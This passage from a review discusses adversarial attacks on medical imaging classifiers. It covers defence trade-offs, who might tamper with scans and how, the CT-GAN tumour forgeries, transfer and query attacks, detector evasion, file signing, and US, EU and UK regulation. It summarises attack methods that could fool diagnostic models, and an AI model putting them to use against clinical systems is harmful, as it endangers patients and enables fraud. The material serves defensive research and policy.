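Han and colleagues also asked six radiologists to rate saliency maps, which show how strongly the network's loss responds to each pixel. The radiologists rated maps for 100 images of each kind on a scale from 0 (no relation to the disease) to 5 (points clearly to it). The table gives the average scores.

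| Images | Undefended | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with dual batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The improvement is large, but the best average is still below 3, the score for a definite but partial match. The radiologists rated the maps but did not use them to make diagnoses. Han and colleagues say it is an open question whether such maps make diagnosis more accurate.

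### A gain on chest X-rays

On Dong and colleagues' chest X-ray task, adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 raised the AUC on unaltered images. The undefended network scored 71.0%, plain adversarial training scored 73.6%, and MPAdvT, the method designed for medical diagnosis, scored 72.3%. With a budget of 8/255, plain adversarial training was only slightly better than no defence (71.4%), and MPAdvT was slightly worse (70.2%).

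The milder training gave slightly less protection. Under PGD at 4/255, the model's AUC was 1.4 points lower than with plain adversarial training at 8/255.

Mild attacks may have worked as data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images so that a network doesn't memorise the originals. Dong and colleagues trained on only 8,000 X-rays, and an AUC of 71.0% leaves plenty of room for improvement. The gain might disappear against a better-trained undefended network or in repeated runs. Han and colleagues, by contrast, found the largest losses on their smallest datasets, so defences don't reliably improve performance when images are scarce.

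### Attacks and distribution shift

Distribution shift is an unintended difference between the training images and those met in use. A hospital will certainly encounter it, even without an attacker. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) tested seven large pathology models on grading patches of prostate tissue. Accuracy was 72% to 80% when the training and test patches came from the same slide, and 47% to 60% when the test slide was not used for training. Each model lost between 20 and 27 percentage points. The size of the loss is uncertain because the benchmark has only nine slides, from nine patients. All nine came from one institution, so accuracy could fall even further at a new hospital.

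In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) damaged medical images in 40 ways, including metal streaks on CT, ghosting on MRI and uneven staining on slides. None of these is an attack, because none targets a particular model. MedGemma-1.5, a medical vision-language model, located the right structure in 69.2% of clean images but 29.0% of damaged ones. Nine of the 15 kinds of damage that hurt segmentation most were specific to medical imaging, so a test with ordinary blur and noise would have missed them.

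How developers adapted a model to its task also mattered. When Cui and colleagues retrained all the weights of two segmentation models, damage lowered the overlap between the predicted and true outlines by an average of 0.025, on a scale from 0 to 1. With LoRA, which needs less computing power because it trains only a small number of added weights, the drop was 0.048. None of the models had adversarial training, so the benchmark can't show whether a defence would have helped.

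Adversarial training may not help in general with new stains or scanners, because it makes a network less sensitive to tiny changes in pixel values, whereas a new stain or scanner can change the whole image visibly. Robustness to ordinary corruptions does not guarantee robustness to attacks either. The ZACH-ViT network of Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero coped well with ordinary corruptions but not with PGD.

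In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that adversarial training alone left X-ray and ultrasound classifiers sensitive to a change in contrast. Adding contrast changes and other augmentations to the training made the networks more stable. Their combined method, RTDA, kept its accuracy on unaltered X-rays and mammograms but lost a little on ultrasound. However, the most stable networks had been trained on the same kind of contrast change, so the results are little evidence of how they would handle an unanticipated shift.

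Mouton and colleagues measured encouraging gains, but only on very small, artificially damaged images. On Han and colleagues' X-rays from another institution, the defended networks did no better than the undefended one.

### Calibration and patient subgroups

A defence can also change how far a doctor can trust the model's predicted probabilities. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the disease is present, 0 if not). For a prediction of 90%, the squared difference is 0.01 if the patient has the disease and 0.81 if not. The score gets worse when a model makes more errors or is overconfident, so it can't show which has changed. A calibration curve, which plots confidence against accuracy, would separate the two.

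TRADES penalises any drop in confidence that an attack can cause, and training can avoid this penalty by making the network less confident even without an attack. If a hospital kept the threshold it used for the undefended network, the defended one might then flag far fewer patients, even with the same AUC. Han and colleagues' comparison of sensitivity and specificity would not show this, because they chose a new threshold for each network.

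None of these medical studies reports the loss of performance on clean images by age, sex, ethnicity or scanner, and an average can hide a large loss in a small group. If overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 87% and the whole loss falls on a group that makes up a tenth of diseased patients, sensitivity in that group drops by 30 percentage points. The pneumonia result of Han and colleagues suggests that performance may drop more for rare findings. The network has fewer examples of a rare disease from which to learn a robust feature, and the same could apply to patient groups that are rare in the training data.

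### How many attacks would justify the cost

In this invented example, a defence lowers a model's sensitivity on unaltered images from 90% to 87% but raises it on attacked images from 0% to 60%. The table shows how many of 1,000 patients with the disease the model would miss.

| Share of their images attacked | Missed without the defence | Missed with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 130 |
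| 1% | 109 | 133 |
| 4.8% | 143 | 143 |
| 10% | 190 | 157 |

The defence prevents more misses than it causes only if attackers alter more than about 4.8% of diseased patients' images. In general, if the defence costs c points of sensitivity without an attack and gains g points under attack, the break-even share is

c / (c + g).

Here that is 3/63, or 4.8%. With a clean loss of one point instead of three, it would be 1/61, or 1.6%. The clean loss matters so much because it applies to every unaltered scan. Even a small loss is therefore worth measuring accurately, although that takes many diseased patients.

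The same formula works for balanced accuracy if attackers target every class equally often. On Mouton and colleagues' colon tissue task, adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy by 12.47 points on unattacked images and raised it by 57.45 points under AutoAttack, so it breaks even when attackers alter 18% of images. For the retinal scans the break-even share is 15%, and few hospitals would expect attackers to alter that many.

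The defence's gain under attack is also less certain than its loss when nobody attacks. In the invented example, if a stronger attack reduced the defended model's sensitivity to 30%, the break-even share would rise from 4.8% to 9.1%.

The calculation treats all misses as equally bad, but an attacker can choose the victim. A few alterations aimed at one patient, or at the scans that decide a drug trial, could do more harm than the same number of ordinary misses. A hospital might reasonably accept some extra ordinary errors to prevent that harm. But a radiologist who also reads the scans may catch many of the model's misses, whether or not an attacker caused them.

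False positives are missing too. In a screening programme with 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease, losing three percentage points of sensitivity means three more missed cases, while losing one percentage point of specificity means 99 more false alarms. Some attackers would also want a healthy scan to look diseased, for example to support a false insurance claim, and sensitivity doesn't measure protection against that.

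A gain in sensitivity under distribution shift would reduce the defence's average loss when nobody attacks. Suppose 10% of the unattacked images are blurred or noisy, and the defence raises sensitivity on those by ten points while lowering it by three on the rest. The average loss without an attack is then 1.7 points, and the break-even share falls to 2.8%. If more than 23% of the images were degraded, the defence would prevent more misses than it caused even without attacks. But training on blurred and noisy images might give the same benefit with a smaller loss of sensitivity on the other images, so a fair comparison would include an undefended model trained that way.

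## Who could attack a clinical system, and how

Whether attackers would alter enough scans to reach the break-even share depends on who can access the images and what they would gain. The same facts determine how to test a defence. Robust accuracy measured against an attacker who knows every weight in the network is little evidence of how well the defence would work against a clinic that sees only whether an insurer paid its last claim. A defence can therefore be validated only against a stated threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can query.

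*Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) distinguishes poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, from evasion, in which the attacker alters images given to the trained model. Margin-based and randomised defences are designed to counter evasion.

### From the scanner to the clinician

A scanner usually saves its images as DICOM files, the standard format in medicine, and sends them over the hospital network to an archive called a PACS (picture archiving and communication system). Software then makes a smaller copy for the model, whose result goes to a clinician or feeds directly into a decision such as a referral or payment. People could interfere at each point:

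| Point | Who could interfere | What they might gain |
|---|---|---|
| At the scanner | The operator, or a patient using someone else's identity | An insurance payout or disability benefit |
| Between scanner and archive | Someone who connects a device to the hospital network | Harm to a chosen patient |
| In the archive | Staff with permission to edit, an intruder, malware | A ransom, sabotaged research, a hidden mistake |
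| In the copy made for the model | IT staff or a software supplier | A false result from an image that still looks right in the archive |
| On submission to an insurer or regulator | The clinic or company that submits the images | A paid claim or an approved drug |
| After the model | Anyone who can edit the report | Any of these, without altering an image |

The point of attack also limits the method, because changes made before the model's copy have to survive any rounding.

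### The case that the threat is real

Money is the most plausible motive for an attack. Finlayson and colleagues drew attention to billing fraud in 2019, and *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) develops the argument. Where insurers pay for each service, as in the United States, some providers already manipulate diagnostic codes to influence payments. If an insurer used a model to check the images behind a claim, a provider could alter the images too, and this might be harder to detect than a false code. A company could do the same with images from a drug trial. These attackers already handle the images, so they don't have to break into a system. Bortsova and colleagues cite an estimate that fraud and error together account for 6.19% of health spending worldwide, about $455 billion, though this figure isn't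 specific to imaging.

Outsiders have other motives. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) suggests that someone could add a tumour to a politician's scan to force a resignation, or alter a few scans and demand payment for revealing which ones. A quick internet search found 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 PACS servers exposed online. Bortsova and colleagues cite a later investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on unprotected servers in 67 countries. Being able to read an image doesn't mean being able to change it, but in a penetration test, a staged break-in to check security, Mirsky and colleagues covertly connected a device to a CT scanner in a working hospital, then intercepted and altered its scans.

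The same team built software that automatically adds lung cancer to a scan or removes it. The software cuts out a small block, has a neural network fill the gap with cancerous or healthy tissue, adds noise to hide the join and pastes the block back. A leading lung cancer screening model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan the team had altered.

### The case that it is remote

Someone who can edit an archive has easier ways to do harm than altering pixels. They can delete scans, encrypt the archive and demand a ransom, put one patient's name on another's scan, or rewrite the report. A swapped scan can mislead both the model and the radiologist, and no defence of the model would prevent it. The 2018 hospital attacks that Mirsky and colleagues mention led to data breaches and interrupted services, which attackers can cause without changing any images.

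Their forged tumours aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense either, because they change what the scan shows, so even a perfectly robust model would base its output on the altered image.

An adversarial example is worth the effort mainly when the model's output alone settles a decision but a person may look at the image later, as when an insurer approves claims automatically and audits a few of them. An attacker has less reason to use one in a hospital where a radiologist reads every scan, because the radiologist can still see the tumour. Dong and colleagues take the threat seriously but concede that it can be difficult to imagine how attackers would carry out such an attack in practice.

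The evidence so far comes from experiments. The hospital intrusion was a test, and Bortsova and colleagues describe fraud with adversarial examples as a future possibility. Neither shows that a criminal has used an adversarial example against an imaging model in clinical use. Such an attack may still have happened, because a successful one would look like an ordinary model error, and a hospital that didn't keep the exact input could not tell the difference afterwards.

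### Can ordinary noise cause the same errors?

The developers of IMA, the margin-based method tested on COVID-19 scans, argue that ordinary noise can cause such errors without an attack. If they are right, a defence would be useful even if nobody attacked, so the small number of likely attackers would matter much less.

Noise is far less efficient than an attacker. Suppose an image lies at an L2 distance m from a flat decision boundary, and each pixel receives independent noise with standard deviation σ. The chance that the noise pushes the image over the boundary is

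Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. On a chest window 1,500 HU wide, the 21 HU of noise measured in CT scans at the regular dose is 0.014 of the intensity range, or about 3.6 grey levels. Take a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels with m = 0.1. If every pixel counts equally, an attacker can cross the boundary by changing each one by about a ninth of a grey level. The noise is more than 30 times as large in every pixel, but it crosses the boundary less than once in a billion tries, because its effects on the score mostly cancel. Only at a much shorter distance does it become a realistic cause of error. At m = 0.03 the chance is 1.6%.

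Real noise is partly shared between neighbouring pixels and real boundaries curve, so the true risk from noise could be higher. But the error rate on unaltered test images limits that risk, because those images already contain noise from the camera or scanner that took them. The undefended fundus classifier of Ma and colleagues misclassified 9% of unaltered images, from all causes, and 100% of attacked ones.

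The claim is more convincing when the noise is unlike anything in the training images, as with the artificial corruptions that made Mouton and colleagues' ordinary tissue classifier fail. Dong and colleagues describe a similar case in CT reconstruction. Huang and colleagues found a network sensitive to Poisson noise, the random variation in the number of X-rays that reach the detector, and adding that noise to the training data made the network more robust. So ordinary noise can cause errors without an attacker, but training on realistic noise is a more direct remedy than training on attacks.

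### Attacking without access to the model

Most outsiders and many fraudsters would not have a copy of the model. They would have to train a substitute and rely on attack transferability, the chance that an image altered to fool one model also fools another.

Bortsova and colleagues tested this on retinopathy in fundus images, disease on chest X-rays and breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. They adjusted the size of the changes to make the attacks transfer as well as possible while remaining hard to see. Attacks transferred much better when both the substitute and the target were pretrained on ImageNet photographs, even if the two networks had different designs. The more this pretraining improved a network's performance, the better the attacks transferred. They transferred considerably worse when the attacker and the developer trained on different images, and worse still when the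 network design also differed. Earlier medical studies had assumed that the attacker had the developer's training data, which is realistic for a model built on a public dataset but not for one built on private scans.

Keeping scans private offers only partial protection, though. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Minagi and colleagues, who created attacks on medical models without using any medical images for training.

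Dong and colleagues measured how much adversarial training helps against such attackers. As in their tests of undefended networks, the target was ResNet-18, the no-query attacks were generated on MobileNetV2, and the query-only attack was Square Attack. The table shows accuracy (%) at 8/255. "Defended" means the network had plain adversarial training.

| Task | Undefended, unaltered | Undefended, no-query | Defended, unaltered | Defended, no-query | Defended, query-only |
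|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundus, 2 classes | 71.3 | 10.4 | 58.8 | 55.8 | 43.8 |
| Fundus, 4 grades | 50.0 | 18.7 | 46.7 | 44.6 | 29.2 |
| Skin, 2 classes | 64.9 | 21.2 | 61.2 | 58.1 | 40.0 |
| Skin, 3 classes | 60.0 | 38.5 | 52.0 | 47.5 | 23.5 |

An attacker who can't query the defended network lowers its accuracy by only two to five points. The protection may be weaker if the substitute was undefended, because an attacker who expected adversarial training could train the substitute in the same way. Queries let the attacker do nearly as much damage as AutoAttack, which lowers accuracy by only one to five points more. Limiting repeated submissions is therefore valuable. Square Attack can use thousands of queries per image, and a clinic that submitted the same scan that often would be easy to notice.

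Segmentation is harder to attack without access to the model. At 8/255, transferred attacks reduced the Dice index of an undefended U-Net from 99% to 86% on lungs and from 88% to 78% on skin lesions, far less than attacks with full access did. In another study that Dong and colleagues describe, Bortsova's team still made a segmentation network draw a heart symbol on an X-ray, using a substitute network trained on entirely different images.

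*Beyond Attack Success Rate* reports much higher transfer rates. Attacks transferred between vision transformers 91% to 93% of the time, and between convolutional networks, the older design that includes ResNet, 72% to 82% of the time. But the study is poor evidence of how well attacks transfer between working medical models, because the researchers used networks trained on photographs and didn't train them on the medical images. They also counted every misclassified image as a successful attack, apparently including those the network would have got wrong anyway. Three of the four datasets have five, seven and nine classes, so a network that guessed would be wrong 80% to 89% of the time. Counting these errors as successes would also help explain why a sixteenfold increase in the budget raised transfer between convolutional networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%.

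Bortsova and colleagues recommend that, in addition to using a defence, developers avoid relying only on standard networks and public data, and keep design details private. Secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to build a good substitute model, but it also makes independent testing harder and does not protect against someone who works for the supplier.

### Would a radiologist notice?

Researchers disagree about which kind of alteration is the greater danger. Bortsova and colleagues think small pixel changes are more likely than forged tumours, because realistic forgeries are hard to make. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues think small pixel changes may be easy to catch, because an expert can see that the model's answer doesn't match the image (*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, 2021). That safeguard requires an expert to read the image without simply trusting the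 model, and Joel and colleagues note that some systems are already approved to diagnose without a clinician's input.

Both studies that tested radiologists used forgeries. Mirsky and colleagues gave three radiologists 70 altered and 30 authentic CT scans. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) reports that the radiologists had two, five and seven years of experience. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with an added tumour and called 94% of those with a removed tumour healthy. After being warned that some scans were forged, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with an added tumour and 87% of those with a removed tumour.

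Zhou and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to add signs of cancer to normal mammograms and remove them from cancerous ones, working with 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women. In a GAN, one network makes fake images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. Their diagnostic model had classified 363 test images correctly, but it changed its answer on the forged versions of 251 of them (69.1%). Removing signs of cancer worked on 42 of 44 images, and adding them worked on 209 of 319.

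Five breast imaging specialists then judged whether mammograms were real, without having to make a diagnosis. They first looked at 100 images they knew were real, then at another 100 real images without being told they were real. The main test had 436 images, half of them fake. For training, the specialists studied 100 real images beside their forged versions and a picture of the differences. They then took a second test with 440 new images. The table gives the percentage of each kind they identified correctly.

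| Reader | Years in breast imaging | Fakes, before training | Real images, before | Fakes, after training | Real images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 29 | 94 | 30 | 85 |
| 2 | 13 | 51 | 65 | 65 | 49 |
| 3 | 12 | 35 | 100 | 51 | 97 |
| 4 | 7 | 71 | 94 | 70 | 95 |
| 5 | Under 1 | 44 | 61 | 27 | 65 |

Experience didn't predict success. Training clearly helped only Reader 3. Reader 2 spotted more fakes afterwards but also accepted far fewer real images as real, which suggests this reader had become more willing to call any image fake. Reader 5 did little better than guessing before training and worse after it.

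Even the best reader would struggle in routine work, where forgeries are presumably rare. If one mammogram in 1,000 were fake, someone with Reader 4's initial scores would have a 71% chance of catching it but would also reject about 60 genuine images. Specialists in a clinic would have advantages that the test lacked, such as earlier scans, clinical notes and full-resolution images, but they would not usually be looking for forgeries.

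### Signing, access control and detection

A hospital can also protect the image instead of the model. With file signing, the scanner uses a secret key to create a signature for each file, and any later system can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one pixel, so it detects forged tumours as well as adversarial examples. Signing doesn't reduce diagnostic accuracy.

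| Protection | What it can stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Outsiders, and staff without permission to edit | Stolen passwords, authorised insiders, a clinic altering its own images |
| File signing | Any change between signing and checking | Changes before signing or after checking, stolen keys, old unsigned scans |
| Detection | Attacks similar to those used to train the detector | Attacks designed to evade it, very small changes, false alarms |
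| A defended model | Many small changes, wherever the attacker makes them | Larger changes, forged or swapped scans, stronger attacks within the budget |

Signing a scan works only if the hospital checks the signature before software prepares the scan for the model, because that preparation changes almost every pixel value and the signature no longer matches. The hospital then has to prepare the scan and run the model inside a system that nobody can tamper with. Mirsky and colleagues observe that hospital security policies mostly protect patients' privacy rather than the integrity of the data, so many hospitals may have to start with basic access control.

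Detection needs no change to the scanner. Joel and colleagues trained detectors on altered CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI. Against PGD attacks with a maximum perturbation of 0.004, their best detector was 100% accurate on CT and mammograms and 90.0% accurate on MRI. It was less accurate on smaller perturbations, but these also fooled the classifier less often. The team then compared detection with adversarial training on test sets that were half unaltered and half attacked. The table gives the classifier's accuracy (%).

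| Images | No protection | Detection | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 50.6 | 75.6 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Mammograms | 50.2 | 76.4 | 66.6 | 70.4 |
| Brain MRI | 50.0 | 74.1 | 87.9 | 80.0 |

The columns measure slightly different things. For detection, Joel and colleagues left out the images that the detector caught and counted as errors any unaltered images that it wrongly rejected. A patient whose scan the detector catches still needs a diagnosis from someone else, whereas an adversarially trained model attempts the diagnosis itself.

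All these attacks were designed to fool the classifier, not to evade the detector. Dong and colleagues describe a method by Yao and colleagues that is designed to evade detectors by making an attacked image produce activations in the network's inner layers that resemble those of a genuine image. It can be added to existing attacks. False alarms are a problem even without an attacker. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine scans would raise 1,000 false alarms a year in a hospital that takes 100,000 scans annually.

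For a hospital worried about outsiders, access control and signing are a better first investment than a defended model, because they also stop forgeries that no robust model could recognise. They help an insurer much less against a dishonest clinic, which has legitimate access to its own files. Signing inside the scanner would help if the clinic couldn't extract the key, but the clinic could still scan one patient under another's name. An insurer that accepts unsigned images has to rely on detection, audits and the model itself, so a defended model could add the most there.

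## What regulators ask for

A manufacturer usually needs a regulator's permission, or a certificate from an approved inspection body, before it can sell an imaging model for clinical use. Manufacturers must comply with the law, and guidance describes how a regulator expects them to do so, but they may choose another way. Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

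Among the laws of the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, only the EU's AI Act explicitly requires medical device makers to address adversarial examples. As of early October 2026, that requirement does not yet apply to them.

### United States: security law and guidance

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is the binding US law on device security. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to a cyberattack, which includes most imaging models on a hospital network. The law doesn't mention adversarial examples, but it requires the manufacturer to plan for new vulnerabilities, list the device's software components and provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure.

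Premarket guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), explains how to meet these duties. It recommends threat modelling and security testing for device software generally, so each manufacturer has to work out whether altered images threaten its own model. The FDA states that "should" in its guidance means recommended, not required. The current version is dated 3 February 2026, and DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes it as a Level 2 revision, a category for minor policy changes and technical clarifications.

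The FDA addresses altered images directly in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which is still a draft marked "Not for implementation". The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months.

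### What the FDA draft says about altered images

The FDA uses "model evasion" to describe attacks in which someone crafts or modifies inputs so that a model misclassifies them. It suggests that manufacturers consider adversarial training and strict checks that inputs conform to expected patterns. It also warns that adversarial training may lower accuracy, and asks manufacturers to explain how they manage the trade-off. The explanation could include any loss of accuracy on unaltered scans.

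The draft asks for at least two security tests, penetration testing and fuzz testing. Fuzz testing feeds a program malformed inputs to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. Both tests can miss an adversarial example because it is a valid image file that the software reads normally. Random inputs are also a poor substitute for an attack because their effects on the model's score mostly cancel out, as those of scanner noise do.

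The FDA is much more specific about clinical performance. It suggests that data from at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, and recommends reporting results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinical site and scanner type. It also wants the manufacturer to set success criteria before the study and justify them clinically. For a diagnostic device, a confidence limit on the result should meet the target, not just the estimate. The cybersecurity section has no equivalent recommendations for performance under attack.

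Some of the clinical recommendations would still expose weaknesses in a defence. The FDA asks for repeatability studies where feasible, which would show how often a randomised defence gives different answers for the same scan. It also warns that software can appear more accurate if it discards low-quality images and so avoids difficult cases. As a check, it recommends counting every discarded case as an error. The same check would suit a smoothed classifier that abstains. With abstentions counted as errors, a classifier that abstained on 12% of scans and was right on 90% of the rest would have an accuracy of 79%.

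The draft is not in force but may already be affecting reviews. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's security questions about AI devices, including some that don't connect to the internet. The firm attributes the increase to the draft and to AAMI CR515:2025, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation's report on the security of machine-learning devices. The FDA has recognised that report, which lists 15 types of threat, including inputs designed to cause misclassification. The firm's examples of the new questions concern data management, data poisoning and access to personal data, so they don't show that reviewers routinely ask for attack results.

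Neither document settles what a manufacturer should do about models that write text, such as answers to questions about scans. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026, but National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper sets no current regulatory expectations.

### Updates to a cleared model

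Manufacturers often retrain a model after the FDA has authorised it. US law lets them make certain changes without a new submission if the FDA has approved a predetermined change control plan. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, a plan sets out what modifications the manufacturer will make and how it will assess them. The FDA's guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final but not binding.

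How well a plan protects robustness depends on the tests the manufacturer includes. If a manufacturer retrained a defended network without adversarial training and tested only clean accuracy under its plan, the update could look like an improvement. On Dong and colleagues' two-class fundus task, clean accuracy would have risen by 12.5 percentage points. The plan would need to include a test under adversarial attack to detect the loss of robustness.

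### What public summaries can show

The FDA publishes a summary for most devices it authorises. In the draft, the FDA recommends that this summary describe the type of model and its limitations, the training and validation data, the statistical confidence of the predictions and any plans for updates. The list does not include results under attack. Cybersecurity documents go in a different part of the submission, and manufacturers can leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of the public summary.

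A summary without a robust accuracy figure is weak evidence that nobody tested for adversarial examples, because the manufacturer may have run such tests and reported them only to the FDA. A hospital that wants the results, including the attack and perturbation budget used, will probably have to ask the manufacturer.

### European Union: Article 15 and the Medical Device Regulation

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, including inputs designed to make the model err ("adversarial examples or model evasion").

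Article 15 lets a manufacturer choose between defending the model and protecting the images, for example with access controls, signatures or a detector. The manufacturer's instructions must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but Article 15 doesn't explicitly require a figure for robust accuracy. It instead requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

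The EU AI Act classes a medical device as high-risk if it is an AI system, or uses one as a safety component, and if EU device law also requires an outside body to assess it. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Software that analyses tissue slides generally comes under a parallel law, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR). The manufacturer can combine the documents required by the AI Act and the relevant device regulation, and the same body can check them together.

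The AI Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, moved the date to 2 August 2028, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* gives an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as some used in employment or education. The later date applies to medical devices that are high-risk under product safety law. The Act's transitional rules exempt most systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly.

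Until then, the MDR is the main binding law for medical imaging models in the EU. It requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including risk management and information security. It doesn't mention adversarial examples or specify how to test for them, but a manufacturer could find it hard to argue that these requirements exclude a well-known type of attack.

During the Omnibus negotiations, the European Parliament proposed leaving medical devices to the MDR and IVDR, but Taylor Wessing reports that the final law kept the AI Act's requirements alongside them. The arrangement could change again, because the European Commission has made a similar proposal in a separate revision of the two device laws. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the AI Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply directly to these devices. Sebastian Fischer of TÜV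 SÜD, a testing and certification company, told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that the requirements would effectively move into the device laws. The final wording would determine whether the duty to address adversarial examples survived.

Article 15 of the AI Act adds an explicit duty on adversarial examples, but how much it raises the standard depends on the tests that manufacturers and assessors choose. The industry association MedTech Europe argues that the device laws are already rigorous and that the Act adds complexity without raising the standard.

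Billing fraud seems the most plausible motive for an attack, but device law may not cover it. A model that an insurer uses only to check claims is probably not a medical device, because its purpose is not to diagnose or treat anyone. Article 15 of the AI Act would then apply only if the Act classed the model as high-risk for another reason. Even if Article 15 applied, a clinic that altered its own images might not count as an "unauthorised" third party, since the insurer had invited it to submit images.

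### United Kingdom

The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are binding in the UK but have no equivalent of Article 15. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator, helped the FDA and Health Canada write ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles include good security practices but specify no attack test. Under the government's voluntary code of practice on AI security, developers should test models for security before release. Great Britain also accepts many devices approved under EU law, so Article 15 could affect British hospitals once it applies.

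### Voluntary taxonomies and standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, most recently revised in 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life when they occur. The main defences it identifies against evasion attacks are adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model's output stays within stated limits. The taxonomy gives manufacturers and regulators a common vocabulary for describing a threat model, but it is not a test procedure.

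The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, reviews statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, a 2023 standard, covers formal methods, including how to check whether a network's output is stable across a range of inputs. The user defines that range, so a manufacturer could follow the standard with a range far too narrow to matter, or one so wide that it includes changes that erase a lesion.

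The table lists the main texts, their legal force in early October 2026 and the tests they call for.

| Text | Force | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| US Section 524B | Binding | None named |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Recommended | General security testing |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Not in force | Fuzz and penetration tests at least |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Recommended | The manufacturer's tests for each planned change |
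| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Verification and validation, with no attack named |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 | None named |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Binding | No attack named |
| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary | None required |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Voluntary | Methods and limits that the user chooses |

None of these texts sets a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy, and none requires testing against a particular attack or a clinical study of performance under attack.

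### Flexibility or a gap?

Regulators have good reasons not to set one number for every device. The same budget in grey levels allows a much larger physical change on a chest CT window than on a brain window. A minimum robust accuracy of 50% might be demanding for a task with nine classes but trivial for one where most patients are healthy. Tests also go out of date, and a regulator that had required plain PGD in 2018 would have accepted defences that AutoAttack broke two years later. The FDA doesn't set a general minimum for sensitivity on unaltered images either, because the acceptable figure depends on the disease and on how doctors use the device.

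But this freedom lets weak tests pass. PGD made Dong and colleagues' undefended skin classifier look more robust than it was, and the attack on MedRDF probably left out most of the defence. A manufacturer could submit either kind of result without breaking any stated rule on attack strength. A reviewer could ask for a better test but would have no published minimum to enforce, and two reviewers might reach different decisions on the same evidence.

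Regulators could close much of this gap without choosing a universal number. They could require each manufacturer to state its threat model, justify its budget clinically, set a pass mark before testing and commission an attack designed for the finished defence. The FDA draft already recommends setting clinically justified criteria in advance for ordinary performance, and the agency could extend this to performance under attack when it finalises the text. In the EU, technical standards supporting the AI Act could do the same, because a manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

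## What a clinical validation would have to show

A manufacturer of a defended imaging device could claim that the defence resists attack in the laboratory, that the device still diagnoses correctly, or that patients are better off with it. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. A network that gives every scan the same answer withstands every attack but is useless for diagnosis. A device can also improve diagnosis without helping patients because, as Kulkarni and colleagues point out, diagnosis is only one of the steps that lead to treatment.

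Researchers who test defences and researchers who evaluate clinical AI have written separate guidance. For clinical AI, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a paper on drugs for an irregular heartbeat, sets out six stages: development with internal validation, external validation, a silent run, an early study with clinicians, a randomised trial and surveillance after release. The table adapts these stages to a defended imaging device and combines them with the guidance on testing defences. It is a proposal, not an established standard.

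| Step | Claim it tests | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Written claim and threat model | All three | Both kinds of guidance |
| Adaptive attacks on the locked device by an independent team | Resists attack | Guidance on testing defences |
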